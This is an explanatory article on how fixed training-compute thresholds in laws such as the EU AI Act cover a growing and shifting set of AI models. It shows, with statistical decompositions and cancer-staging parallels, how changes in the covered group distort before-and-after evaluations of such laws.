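# Fixed compute thresholds and the changing set of AI models they regulate

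## Compute thresholds and why they cover more models each year

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, fixed in a law, above which an AI model is subject to extra safety requirements. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. A US executive order of October 2023 used 10^26, ten times as much, and other laws have since adopted the same number. A law's covered models are those above its threshold on a given date.

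The operations counted are those a computer performs while training the model. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters to improve the prediction. Bigger models and more text both require more arithmetic. Developers keep increasing both, so more models exceed a fixed threshold each year.

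### Training compute and the FLOP

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, used to build a model from start to finish. Chip speed, by contrast, is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) connects the two with an example. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so one chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

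Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text behind it can estimate its training compute on paper. Multiply the parameters by the tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), then multiply by six. The six comes from two passes that the computer makes for every token. Going forward through the model to produce a guess takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Going backward, to work out how each parameter should change, takes roughly four. Take an invented model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text:

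6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is just over the EU line. With half the text, the same model would come to 6 × 10^24 and stay under it.

Outsiders don't know the parameter count or dataset size of most leading models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models, uses these figures where developers disclose them, and otherwise estimates training compute from the number of chips and the length of the run. It estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in Transformer, discusses leaked data that point to about 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. At full speed, those chips would have performed about 6.4 × 10^25 operations, so Epoch AI's estimate implies that they ran at about a third of that speed on average. That is believable,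 since chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI infers a model's compute from its test scores. On models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Individual errors can be far larger. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, warns that outside estimates can be off by as much as a factor of 30, and that half of the models researchers would like to chart have no estimate. Regulators require companies to know the true figures, but companies seldom publish them. Every number below for a named model is therefore an outside estimate, and a model estimated to be within a few-fold of a threshold could be above or below it.

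### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers care about whether a model could, for example, help someone break into a power grid or behave in ways its developer cannot control. The compute used to train a model is harmless in itself and is at best a hint of those dangers.

Training compute is still a fairly good indicator of a model's risk. Researchers have found that prediction error falls predictably as training compute rises, a relationship described by scaling laws, and lower error tends to go with broader abilities. More capable models can do more damage if misused. People also use them more widely and rely on them more heavily, so any failure does more harm.

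The practical advantages probably mattered as much. A developer can calculate compute easily and estimate it before training starts, while a regulator still has time to ask questions. No one can test a model's capabilities before it exists or count its users before release. Compute is also hard to hide, because a run of this size needs thousands of chips, and the company that rents them out can check how much work they did without learning anything about the model's design. Developers gain little by training less to stay under the threshold, because less compute produces a weaker model if the methods are the same. Finally, training runs that use more compute cost more, so a high threshold exempts small companies and university groups.

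Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, want regulators to use compute as an "initial filter" to quickly pick out models that deserve notification, testing and closer examination. The results of that examination should then determine which precautions a developer must take. On their account, a model above the threshold is worth examining but not necessarily dangerous. The filter will include some harmless models and miss some harmful ones.

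Heim and Koessler were answering, among others, the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that fixed thresholds would soon be out of date. They accept part of this, calling compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and they say regulators should update the thresholds. They defend using compute because better proxies, such as direct tests of capability, are much harder to measure early. This argument supports using a threshold as a filter, but gives less support for treating the models above it as a stable population to study.

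### How fast the line falls behind

The largest training runs have grown quickly. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-4 took about seventy times as much, which already put it at roughly twice the EU's threshold while European lawmakers were negotiating the Act. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, or 46 times the threshold.

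Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, gives a similar rate of fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months, and an Epoch AI summary adds a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. An earlier Epoch AI study tested such rates by projecting forward from GPT-3. The largest run in March 2023 should have used about 10^25 FLOP at fourfold annual growth and about 3 × 10^25 at fivefold, and GPT-4's training compute was between the two.

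Compound growth at 4.6-fold a year opens a gap very fast. The table starts from Grok-3 and carries that rate forward.

| Date | Largest run at 4.6-fold growth (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (Grok-3) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46 |
| February 2026 | 2.1 × 10^27 | about 210 |
| February 2027 | 9.7 × 10^27 | about 970 |
| February 2028 | 4.5 × 10^28 | about 4,500 |

Relative to the training compute of frontier models, a fixed threshold falls by a factor of 4.6 in one year, 21 in two years and 97 in three, wherever it was first set.

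Actual runs since Grok-3 seem to have lagged behind the table. xAI's next model, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, hardly more than Grok-3. In an October 2026 New York Times analysis, Bhatia (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at just under 10^27 (Italian version, *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*). The 4.6-fold annual trend would have put the largest run near 6 × 10^27 by then. Growth from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra works out at three- to fourfold a year.

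One reason is a shortage of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a 10^27 run in 2025 would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Another is that developers found they could improve models with less compute by training them further after the main run on tasks that require step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5, in 2025, used less compute in its main run than GPT-4.5 had a few months earlier. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI notes that if runs stop getting longer, overall growth could slow again after 2027 unless developers add chips faster.

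Even if training compute grew threefold a year from Grok-3's level, the largest training runs would still use more than 1,200 times the EU's threshold by February 2028.

Models just above a 10^25 FLOP threshold keep getting stronger even as the threshold falls steadily further behind in compute, because training methods improve and a given amount of compute yields a more capable model each year. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them much less, and that these included models that had advanced the state of the art. 机器之心 reported the statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), and backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure counts later rounds of training as well as the main run. The largest Claude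 models may well have used more, since McCandlish referred only to most models, but the most capable models are no longer reliably the ones trained with the most compute.

### What this does to a comparison over time

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the AI Act has made developers more careful. In 2025 and again in 2028, an evaluator scores every covered model on how thoroughly its developer tested it for dangerous abilities, and averages the scores for each year. The 2025 group consists mostly of the flagship models of a few rich companies. The 2028 group is likely to include those companies' newer models and also many from smaller developers, whose training runs have since grown past 10^25. If the average has dropped, the law may have failed, or every developer may have improved while the newcomers started from a lower level. The regulator can't tell which from the two averages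 alone.

### How a covered group changes

The set of regulated models can change because new models exceed the compute threshold, because lawmakers change the threshold, or because regulators change how they count compute. An evaluator needs to know which of these happened, since each affects the data differently.

A fixed threshold can cover more models without any decision by officials. A developer whose largest run so far used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU's threshold, will cross it in just over a year if its runs grow 4.6-fold annually. Dozens of developers can do this even if the largest runs stop growing, because coverage depends on how many runs exceed 10^25 FLOP, and the largest run did so years ago. Even in Epoch AI's conservative scenario, where spending on the biggest computing clusters levels off, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP keeps rising through 2030. A finished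 model's training compute cannot shrink, so under a fixed threshold old models leave the regulated set only when their developers withdraw them. However, a company that replaces a huge model with a smaller, better-trained one may have a newest model that falls below the threshold.

Moving a threshold changes which models are regulated, even though the models stay the same. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, it would no longer cover GPT-4 but would still cover Grok-3. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that any compute-based rule must either cope with a large number of models or raise its threshold over time. But Heim and Koessler point out that the case for raising it is not clear-cut. Better training methods let developers reach a worrying level of ability with less compute, which argues for a lower threshold. A higher threshold may be justified if regulators learn that models of a certain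 size are fairly safe, or because cheaper computing brings in companies that can less easily afford the paperwork. The number and skill of would-be attackers also matter, as does society's ability to absorb an attack. Two regulators with the same evidence could reasonably move the threshold in opposite directions.

Of the three, the rules for counting compute are the least visible. Developers train a model in stages, starting with pre-training, the main run on a large amount of text, followed by post-training, which includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and practice on tasks with checkable answers. A recital of the AI Act, which is explanatory and not binding, suggests counting the compute from every stage, including compute used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training, and that other companies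 often fine-tune a finished model repeatedly, so nobody could keep the total up to date. They also thought the difference was small. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to pre-training compute, and the largest increase they knew of was about 14%, excluding one small robotics model.

That last argument has become weaker. Transformer reported that by late 2025, post-training had grown so much that its cost was becoming comparable to that of the main run. A model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and the same amount of post-training would be exempt under the EU's 10^25 threshold if only pre-training counted, but covered if both counted, because its total would be 1.2 × 10^25. A regulator who switched from the narrow rule to the broad one would therefore bring many existing models under regulation at once.

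The number of covered models also depends on what counts as one model. Epoch AI counts only distinct main training runs, so its figures treat DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one entry, because the Chinese company DeepSeek built R1 by post-training V3. A law that counted each released variant separately would count them as two models.

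## How a changing set of models distorts a before-and-after average

An evaluator can compare the average score of the models a law covered in 2025 with the average for those it covered in 2028, and split the difference exactly into two parts. One part comes from models covered in both years, and the other comes from models that joined or dropped out. The split requires only the scores and a list of the covered models at each date, but working out what the law caused requires more information.

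### Splitting the change

The law covers continuing models at both dates, entering models only at the later date, and leaving models only at the earlier date. Let A₁ and A₂ be the average scores of all covered models at the earlier and later dates, and let C₁ and C₂ be the continuing models' averages at those dates. E₂ is the entering models' average at the later date, and L₁ is the leaving models' average at the earlier date. The fraction of models covered at the later date that are entering is p, and the fraction of models covered at the earlier date that are leaving is q.

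The earlier group contains only continuing and leaving models, so its average is a blend of theirs:

A₁ = (1 − q) × C₁ + q × L₁ = C₁ − q × (C₁ − L₁)

The right-hand version starts from the continuing models and subtracts the amount by which the leaving models pulled the average down. (If the leaving models scored higher than the others, the subtraction becomes an addition.) The later group contains only continuing and entering models:

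A₂ = (1 − p) × C₂ + p × E₂ = C₂ + p × (E₂ − C₂)

Subtracting the earlier average from the later one gives the identity:

A₂ − A₁ = (C₂ − C₁) + p × (E₂ − C₂) + q × (C₁ − L₁)

The change in the average therefore equals the change among continuing models plus an entry term and a leaving term. The entry term is negative when entering models score below the continuing ones. The leaving term is positive when the models that left had scored below the continuing ones.

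In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a related formula, which splits the difference between two rates into a part due to the rates themselves and a part due to the make-up of the population. Suppose that people over 65 are 10% of an invented country's population and die at a rate of 50 per 1,000 a year, while everyone else dies at 2 per 1,000. The overall death rate is 6.8 per 1,000. Twenty years later the two death rates have fallen to 40 and 1.5, but people over 65 are now 20% of the population, and the overall rate has risen to 9.2. Kitagawa's method holds each factor at its average over the two dates while the other changes, and it attributes a fall of 1.9 to lower death rates and a rise of 4.3 to ageing.

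Her form needs a rate for every group at both dates. A model that enters the covered set has no score as a covered model at the earlier date, and often it did not exist then. Economists who study productivity have the same problem because firms open and close. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) derived the identity above to explain changes in the productivity of industries.

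Much of the paper is about what to compare newcomers with. Older methods compared entering firms' productivity with the whole industry's at the start of the period, or with the average of its start and end levels. In a growing industry, either choice credits newcomers with growth they didn't produce. Suppose ten models rise from 60 to 70 while ten new ones arrive at 70. Removing the newcomers would leave the later average unchanged, so their contribution is zero, and the identity gives zero. Comparing them with the earlier average of 60 would credit them with half of the ten-point gain.

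Melitz and Polanec avoid this by comparing entering firms with continuing firms at the later date and leaving firms with continuing firms at the earlier date. Each term then measures how much the change in the average would differ if that group had never been in the data. Manufacturing productivity in Slovenia rose by 40 to 50% between 1995 and 2000, and the older methods mismeasured the part due to entry and exit by up to 10 percentage points.

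They also weight each firm by its market share. An evaluator could do the same with a model's share of users, but then the continuing models' average could also change because users switch between them. If two models score 80 and 40 and have equal numbers of users, their weighted average is 60. If users switch until the better model has three-quarters of them, the average rises to 70 although neither model has changed. This is real progress for a regulator concerned with the public's exposure to badly tested models, but developers have not become more careful. The examples below count every model equally.

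### Every model improves and the average falls

Suppose a law covers ten models that average 60 out of 100 for how thoroughly their developers test them for dangerous abilities. Three years later the same ten average 70, and twenty more models that have since passed the threshold average 45. Without the law, the original ten would still average 60 and the twenty new ones would average 40. The law has therefore raised the average of both groups.

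The covered average nevertheless drops from 60 to 53.3:

(10 × 70 + 20 × 45) / 30 = 53.3

The identity shows where the drop comes from. No model left, so the leaving term is zero, and two-thirds of the later group entered:

(70 − 60) + (20/30) × (45 − 70) = 10 − 16.7 = −6.7

Even when continuing models improve, a minority of newcomers can lower the average. If continuing models gain ten points and newcomers score 25 points below the continuing models' new average, the overall average falls once newcomers make up more than 10/25, or 40%, of the later group. With six newcomers alongside the original ten, the average still rises slightly, from 60 to 60.6, but with seven it falls to 59.7.

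Now suppose lawmakers decide that thirty models are too many to supervise and raise the threshold, so that the twenty newcomers drop out. The average immediately rises from 53.3 to 70, though no developer has done anything. The continuing models are the original ten, and their scores have not changed, so the leaving term accounts for the whole increase: (20/30) × (70 − 45) = 16.7.

Someone who charts the covered average over the whole period sees 60, then 53.3, then 70, and could easily conclude that the law started badly and then began to work. The average also leaves out any later changes in the twenty models that the law no longer covers. If their developers cut back on testing and the scores fall to 40, the covered average stays at 70.

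### Incident counts rise while the rate falls

Totals can mislead in the same way, and governments tend to publish totals. Suppose developers must report serious incidents involving covered models. In the first year they file two reports for each of ten models, or 20 in all. A few years later they file one report for each of forty models, or 40 in all. The total has doubled even though the number of reports per model has halved.

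Kitagawa's method also splits this change into two parts. The number of models grew by 30, which added 45 reports at the average rate of 1.5 per model. The rate fell by one report per model, which removed 25 reports across an average of 25 models. The net change is the 20 extra reports in the official figures. Total reports doubled under the law while reports per covered model halved, so a newspaper and the regulator could both cite accurate figures and give opposite accounts of whether AI had become safer.

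Neither would have shown much about the law. The newer models may produce fewer reports because fewer people use them, or the thirty additional models may have existed all along, outside the law until officials changed how they count compute. If those thirty had caused an average of 1.5 incidents each in the first year, with no duty to report them, the true number of incidents that year would have been 65, not 20. The official count would then have doubled to 40 while the actual number fell by more than a third.

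### The same trap in cancer statistics

Doctors have met a form of this problem that is easy to miss because it can make every group look better at once. It is called the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke attributed to the American comedian about people who left Oklahoma for California. He supposedly said that their move raised the average intelligence of both states. Both averages would rise if the migrants were below the Oklahoman average but above the Californian one.

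*The Will Rogers phenomenon* (Feinstein, Sosin and Wells, 1985) reports the effect in lung cancer. The study compared patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. Doctors sort patients into stages by tumour size and how far the cancer has spread. Six-month survival was higher in the 1977 group overall and in each of the three main stages, which looked like convincing evidence of better treatment.

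The 1977 patients, however, had undergone many new kinds of scan, which revealed small secondary tumours that caused no symptoms and that doctors in the 1950s would have missed. Patients with such tumours moved from a "good" stage to a "bad" one. They were sicker than the rest of the good stage but healthier than most patients already in the bad stage, so the move raised the survival rates of both stages without lengthening anyone's life.

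Reclassification alone could not explain why survival also rose for all the patients taken together. Feinstein and colleagues pointed to what they called a zero-time shift, in which the later patients' survival was counted from an earlier point in their disease. Survival is usually measured from diagnosis, so finding a tumour earlier lengthens the measured survival time even if the patient dies on the same day. To check their explanation, the researchers sorted both sets of patients again by symptoms, which better scans do not alter. The earlier and later patients then had similar survival rates.

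A later study from Feinstein's group staged the same patients twice, once with only the older kinds of test and once with all the newer ones. *The «Will Rogers Effect» on Stage Grading* (Testa, Nahum and colleagues, 1999) summarises its results. About 15% of patients moved into the worst stage. Six-month survival rose by six percentage points in stage I, to 89%, by one in stage II, to 62%, and by five in stage III, to 44%. The patients' outcomes were the same under both stagings, so the whole improvement came from relabelling. With a finer system of five stages, 25% of patients moved, because more boundaries gave them more chances to cross one. A law with several compute thresholds would also give models more chances to change category.

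Patients can also change stage without any new tests. Stander and Stander, in *A simple method for correcting for the Will Rogers phenomenon*, point out that redefining a group has the same effect as moving its members. They use data on 3,147 breast cancer patients whom researchers classified first under one edition of the American staging rules and then under the next. The new rules moved 323 patients from stage 2 to stage 3, 20 from stage 3 to stage 4, and 20 from stage 4 to stage 3.

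| Stage | Five-year survival, old rules | Five-year survival, new rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 82.9% | 86.1% |
| 3 | 50.6% | 59.0% |
| 4 | 14.4% | 12.6% |

Weighting each stage by its number of patients gives an overall survival rate of 72.8% under either set of rules.

AI regulation has two such groups, the models a law covers and the models it doesn't. In the earlier example, when lawmakers raise the threshold, the twenty models that score 45 leave the covered group, and its average rises from 53.3 to 70. If the forty smaller models that the law had never covered averaged 20, adding those twenty raises the uncovered group's average to 28.3. Both averages rise even though no model has changed, and the average of all seventy models stays at 34.3.

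This is a problem for evaluators who use uncovered models as a comparison group to cancel out general trends. Here the covered average rose by 16.7 points and the uncovered average by 8.3. An evaluator who subtracted the second from the first would attribute an effect of about 8 points to the law, although the only change was that lawmakers redrew the boundary.

An apparent improvement can still be real. Congress asked the US General Accounting Office whether progress against cancer was real or a "statistical mirage". GAO's *Cancer Patient Survival* (1987) concluded that survival had truly lengthened between 1950 and 1982 for all but one of the twelve cancers it examined. But the gains were often smaller than the published figures, partly because doctors had changed how they detected cancer and what they called cancer. *The Will Rogers phenomenon, breast cancer and race* cites a later lung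 cancer study that attributed the better survival of stage III and IV patients to stage migration.

### From arithmetic to cause

A law's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, but the identity includes only what happened. In the first example, the continuing models gained ten points, and we can attribute the whole gain to the law only because the example assumed they would otherwise have stayed at 60. If public pressure alone would have raised them to 66, the law's effect on them would be four points, and the identity would be the same.

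Evaluators know less about entering models than about continuing models, which at least have scores from before the law. Entering models were released after the law took effect, so they have no earlier scores. Their score of 45 is on record, but the 40 they would have had without the law is not, and anyone who wants to know how the law affected them has to estimate that figure from other evidence.

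The regime effect is the change that the law caused, and the composition effect is the change that comes only from counting different models. Because the example is invented, we know that without the law the thirty models in the later group would have averaged (10 × 60 + 20 × 40) / 30 = 46.7.

| Quantity in the first example | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Observed change in the covered average | 53.3 − 60 | −6.7 |
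| Regime effect on continuing models | 70 − 60 | +10 |
| Regime effect on entering models | 45 − 40 | +5 |
| Regime effect on the later group as a whole | 53.3 − 46.7 | +6.7 |
| Composition effect | 46.7 − 60 | −13.3 |

The law raised the average score of the later group by 6.7 points, and the plain comparison shows a fall of the same size. (The match is an accident of the chosen numbers.)

The composition effect of −13.3 is smaller than the entry term of −16.7 from the earlier identity. The entry term compares newcomers with continuing models after the law has improved the continuing models by ten points and the newcomers by only five. That five-point difference, multiplied by the newcomers' two-thirds share, accounts for the 3.3-point gap. An evaluator who treated the whole entry term as composition would overstate the distortion.

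The three regime effects in the table are useful for different decisions. A regulator deciding whether to keep the law's duties for the largest developers needs the effect on continuing models. A regulator deciding whether the threshold should keep bringing in smaller developers needs the effect on entering models, which could well be weaker, since a company new to this kind of testing may lack the staff to do it well. Neither average is enough to estimate the effect on public safety, which depends on the gains across all the covered models, with more weight on the widely used ones, and on any change in models the law doesn't cover.

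The law can also affect which models enter the covered set. Suppose ten of the twenty newcomers in the example score 55 and ten score 35, and the developers of the weaker ten decide to train slightly smaller models to stay under the threshold. The covered average then rises from 60 to (10 × 70 + 10 × 55) / 20 = 62.5, instead of falling to 53.3. The law looks more successful because the developers who most needed it have avoided it. Evidence from older laws is needed to judge whether firms really behave this way around fixed thresholds.

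Developers can also take models off the market to escape the law. Suppose ten covered models average 60, with eight at 70 and two at 20. If the developers of the two weak models withdraw them to avoid the cost of compliance, the average rises to 70, and the identity places all ten points in the leaving term. The rise comes entirely from counting fewer models, but the law still caused it. Lawmakers may even have wanted this result, provided that people who relied on the withdrawn models don't switch to something worse that the law doesn't cover.

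In a close parallel from medicine, the measure being evaluated changes which patients are in each group. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* (2026) discusses a quality standard for lung cancer surgery that rates how thoroughly surgeons check the lymph nodes near a tumour. Thorough surgeons find more cancer in the nodes and so move more patients into a worse stage, which raises average survival in both the stage they leave and the one they join. Comparing patients stage by stage would therefore make the standard look beneficial even if it had helped nobody. An AI law could similarly move models into the regulated group by making developers keep better records of their compute. A developer that had never added up its post-training runs might find that its model had been over the threshold all along.

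### When few models stay on the market

The decomposition depends on the continuing models. Their change is the first term of the identity, and both the entering and the leaving models are compared with them. Cancer registries and industry statistics have thousands of patients or firms, but a regulator comparing covered AI models three years apart may have only a handful that were on the market at both dates, since developers replace old models with new ones.

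Suppose the law covers ten models that all score 60. By the later date only one of them remains, alongside 39 new ones that average 50. If the remaining model now scores 80, the covered average is 50.75, a fall of 9.25, which the identity splits into a 20-point gain among continuing models and an entry term of −29.25. If it still scores 60, the covered average is 50.25, the gain among continuing models is zero, and the entry term is −9.75. The overall change differs by only half a point between the two cases, but how the identity splits it between continuing and new models depends almost entirely on one model's score.

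That model is also unlikely to be typical. A developer might keep an old model available for years because large customers have built products on it, and those customers might demand unusually careful testing. Or the developer may have stopped paying attention to the model.

If no model remains from the earlier period, C₁ and C₂ do not exist, and the identity reduces to the difference between the new models' average and the old models' average. This is the comparison the evaluator started with, and it does not separate the effects of general improvement, the law and the change of models.

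An evaluator can avoid this problem by following developers instead of models. A company that had a covered model in 2025 and has a different one in 2028 then counts as continuing, and the change in its score reflects how its practices have changed. This works well for scores that mainly measure what developers do, such as how they test, but less well for scores that measure what the model does, such as how often it helps with a dangerous request. The company's new model may be far more capable, and the score could fall because testers have found more things the model can do wrong, even if the company has become more careful.

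The score also depends on whether the evaluator averages over models or companies. A company with five covered models counts five times in an average of models but once in an average of companies. If that company is the most careful, switching from models to companies reduces its weight and lowers the published score. Switching partway through a series of reports would therefore add another source of false change.

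### When composition does no harm

A change in the covered group does not distort a before-and-after comparison of averages if entering models score the same as continuing models at the later date, and leaving models scored the same as continuing models at the earlier date. The entry and leaving terms are then both zero, however many models enter or leave. This condition depends on the models' scores, not their training compute. Developers of models with similar training compute can have very different habits, and a small newcomer may test as carefully as any other developer.

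Even that is not enough to answer a causal question. In the first example, if the twenty newcomers scored 70, like the original ten, but would still have scored 40 without the law, the covered average would rise from 60 to 70 and the identity would show no distortion from entry. But the later group would have averaged 46.7 without the law, so the law's effect on that group is 23.3 points, more than twice the visible gain. A plain before-and-after comparison measures the law's effect correctly only if the later group would have had the same average without the law as the earlier group did. An evaluator has to support that assumption with outside evidence or use a design that relies on it less, such as reweighting the groups.

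Some questions are about whichever models are covered at the time. A regulator planning next year's inspections needs to know how well tested the models it now supervises are. In the first example, the average is 53.3, and the drop from 60 matters because a typical covered model now needs more attention than before. Likewise, forty incident reports take about twice as much staff time to investigate as twenty, even if each model produces half as many as before.

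## Which models the EU's 10^25 rule covers

An evaluator who wants to split a change in an average needs to know which models the law covered at each date. For the AI Act, this takes more than a list of every model above 10^25 FLOP, because developers can contest the presumption that the threshold creates, a model's compute total depends on what the European Commission counts, and models that reached the European market before August 2025 have two extra years to comply.

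The Act's rules for models apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every company that offers such a model in the EU must document how it built the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Companies have further duties for a smaller class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft and test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. The 10^25 threshold determines which models are presumed to belong to this smaller class.

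### Two routes into the class

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026. A model belongs to the class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities.

The Commission can also add a model to the class by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models already in it. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's guide to the text, gives examples: the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A model well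 under 10^25 FLOP could therefore be covered because millions of people use it. Models added this way would differ from those that cross the compute threshold, because the Commission would have chosen them as especially capable or influential.

The 10^25 FLOP threshold is fixed, while the set of most advanced models changes. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission writes that it expects the level of "high-impact capabilities" to change over time. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP might have been among the most advanced in 2023 and far behind in 2028, yet it is presumed to have high-impact capabilities in both years. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) had already noted that a handful of companies then developed systemic-risk models and that this might change. Article 51 requires the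 Commission to amend the threshold when the state of the art makes that necessary, which it can do by delegated act, without new legislation. The July 2026 text of the article still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

### Notice, objections and designation

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore know about a model long before the public does. Its guidelines ask companies to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins, since they have to plan and reserve the chips by then anyway. If the estimate is below 10^25, the company must keep checking for as long as it develops the model, so a model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP can become covered a year later, after more training, without a new product launch.

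The company may argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10^25, but it has to prove this. It can cite low benchmark scores, for example, but not added safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. The duties apply until the Commission tells the company that it has accepted the argument.

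This procedure could keep the covered group small without any change to the threshold, if the Commission accepts many arguments for leaving the group. The Commission will compare each model with the most advanced ones at the time and consider how far its compute exceeds 10^25. A model just over the line in 2028 should therefore have a much better case than one in 2023. The models that leave would be the weaker ones, and if their developers also test less thoroughly, the group's average score would rise, as it did when lawmakers raised the threshold in the earlier example.

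The law's wording suggests a narrower use of exemptions. Article 52 allows them only "exceptionally", and the company's arguments must clearly call the presumption into question. Compute has also become a weaker guide to how models rank, since some of 2026's leading Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP. A developer could therefore struggle to show that its model is far behind the leading ones just by pointing to a small training run.

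Once the Commission designates a model under the Annex XIII criteria, the company can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 has no matching provision for models that entered the class through the compute presumption, so a model among the best in 2025 may well stay in the class long after newer ones overtake it.

### What counts towards 10^25

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so in practice they determine how companies add up their compute.

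The European Commission's guidelines first define which models are general-purpose. The indicative test is training compute above 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, plus the ability to generate text or speech, or to make images or video from text. The rules exclude a model that only transcribes speech, even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP, but cover an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23. Only a general-purpose model can belong to the systemic-risk class, so a weather model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would not be covered either.

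The Commission based the lower threshold on eight models with very roughly a billion parameters each, whose developers had trained them with between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It had proposed a different value in its public consultation, when its examples included several models below 10^23 FLOP. The value changed because the Commission removed those models from its examples. It considered them unrepresentative because universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research.

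Under the guidelines, which follow the Act's recital, companies must count the compute from every stage of training toward the 10^25 threshold. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, even data they discard, unless the data are public. If a company generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. If it starts from an existing model's parameters, it must also add the compute used to produce them.

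Several things stay out of the total:

- safety tests and other evaluations of the model;
- failed experiments and exploratory research;
- artificial data that is publicly available;
- helper models, such as those that score answers during post-training;
- the "parent" model in distillation, where developers train a small model to imitate a larger one.

Excluding the parent model's training compute can greatly lower a model's total. A small model may learn most of its abilities from a parent trained with 10^26 FLOP while using only 10^24 FLOP in its own training. If the parent generated private training data for the small model, the compute used to generate that data counts, but the far larger amount used to train the parent does not.

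Companies may choose how to estimate compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have used almost 1.3 × 10^25. This error has little effect on long-term trends, since compute that grows 4.6-fold a year grows by 30% in about two months. It matters more when comparing models just above the threshold with models just below it, because some of them will be on the wrong side.

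### When several versions are one model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model begins with its large pre-training run, and everything the same company does to it afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same model. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 would therefore count as one model, as they do in Epoch AI's figures. AI companies update their models constantly, so if each update counted as a new model, the law would soon cover hundreds.

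It is less clear whether the rule covers smaller versions of a covered model. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on a legal blog, concludes that a more efficient variant remains a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from qualified as one. But a distilled model may have had a large pre-training run of its own, which would make it a separate model with a much lower compute total. The guidelines mention distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, but they do not settle this case.

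The rules differ when another company modifies a model. If the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, that company becomes the provider of a new model, with its own duties. If the original was in the systemic-risk class, the Commission presumes that the new model is too. Few modifications are that large today, but the Commission expects the number to rise as companies use more compute for them, which would also increase the number of covered models.

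A company that modifies a systemic-risk model without knowing the original's compute, or being able to estimate it, uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. This can be far lower than the usual threshold, which is a third of the compute used to train the original. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put the usual threshold at about 1.5 × 10^26. A company that modified Grok-3 with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1% of the original amount, would acquire no duties if it knew that figure, but would become a provider if it neither knew the figure nor could estimate it. Developers seldom publish their compute, so a company can come under the law because another company kept its figure secret.

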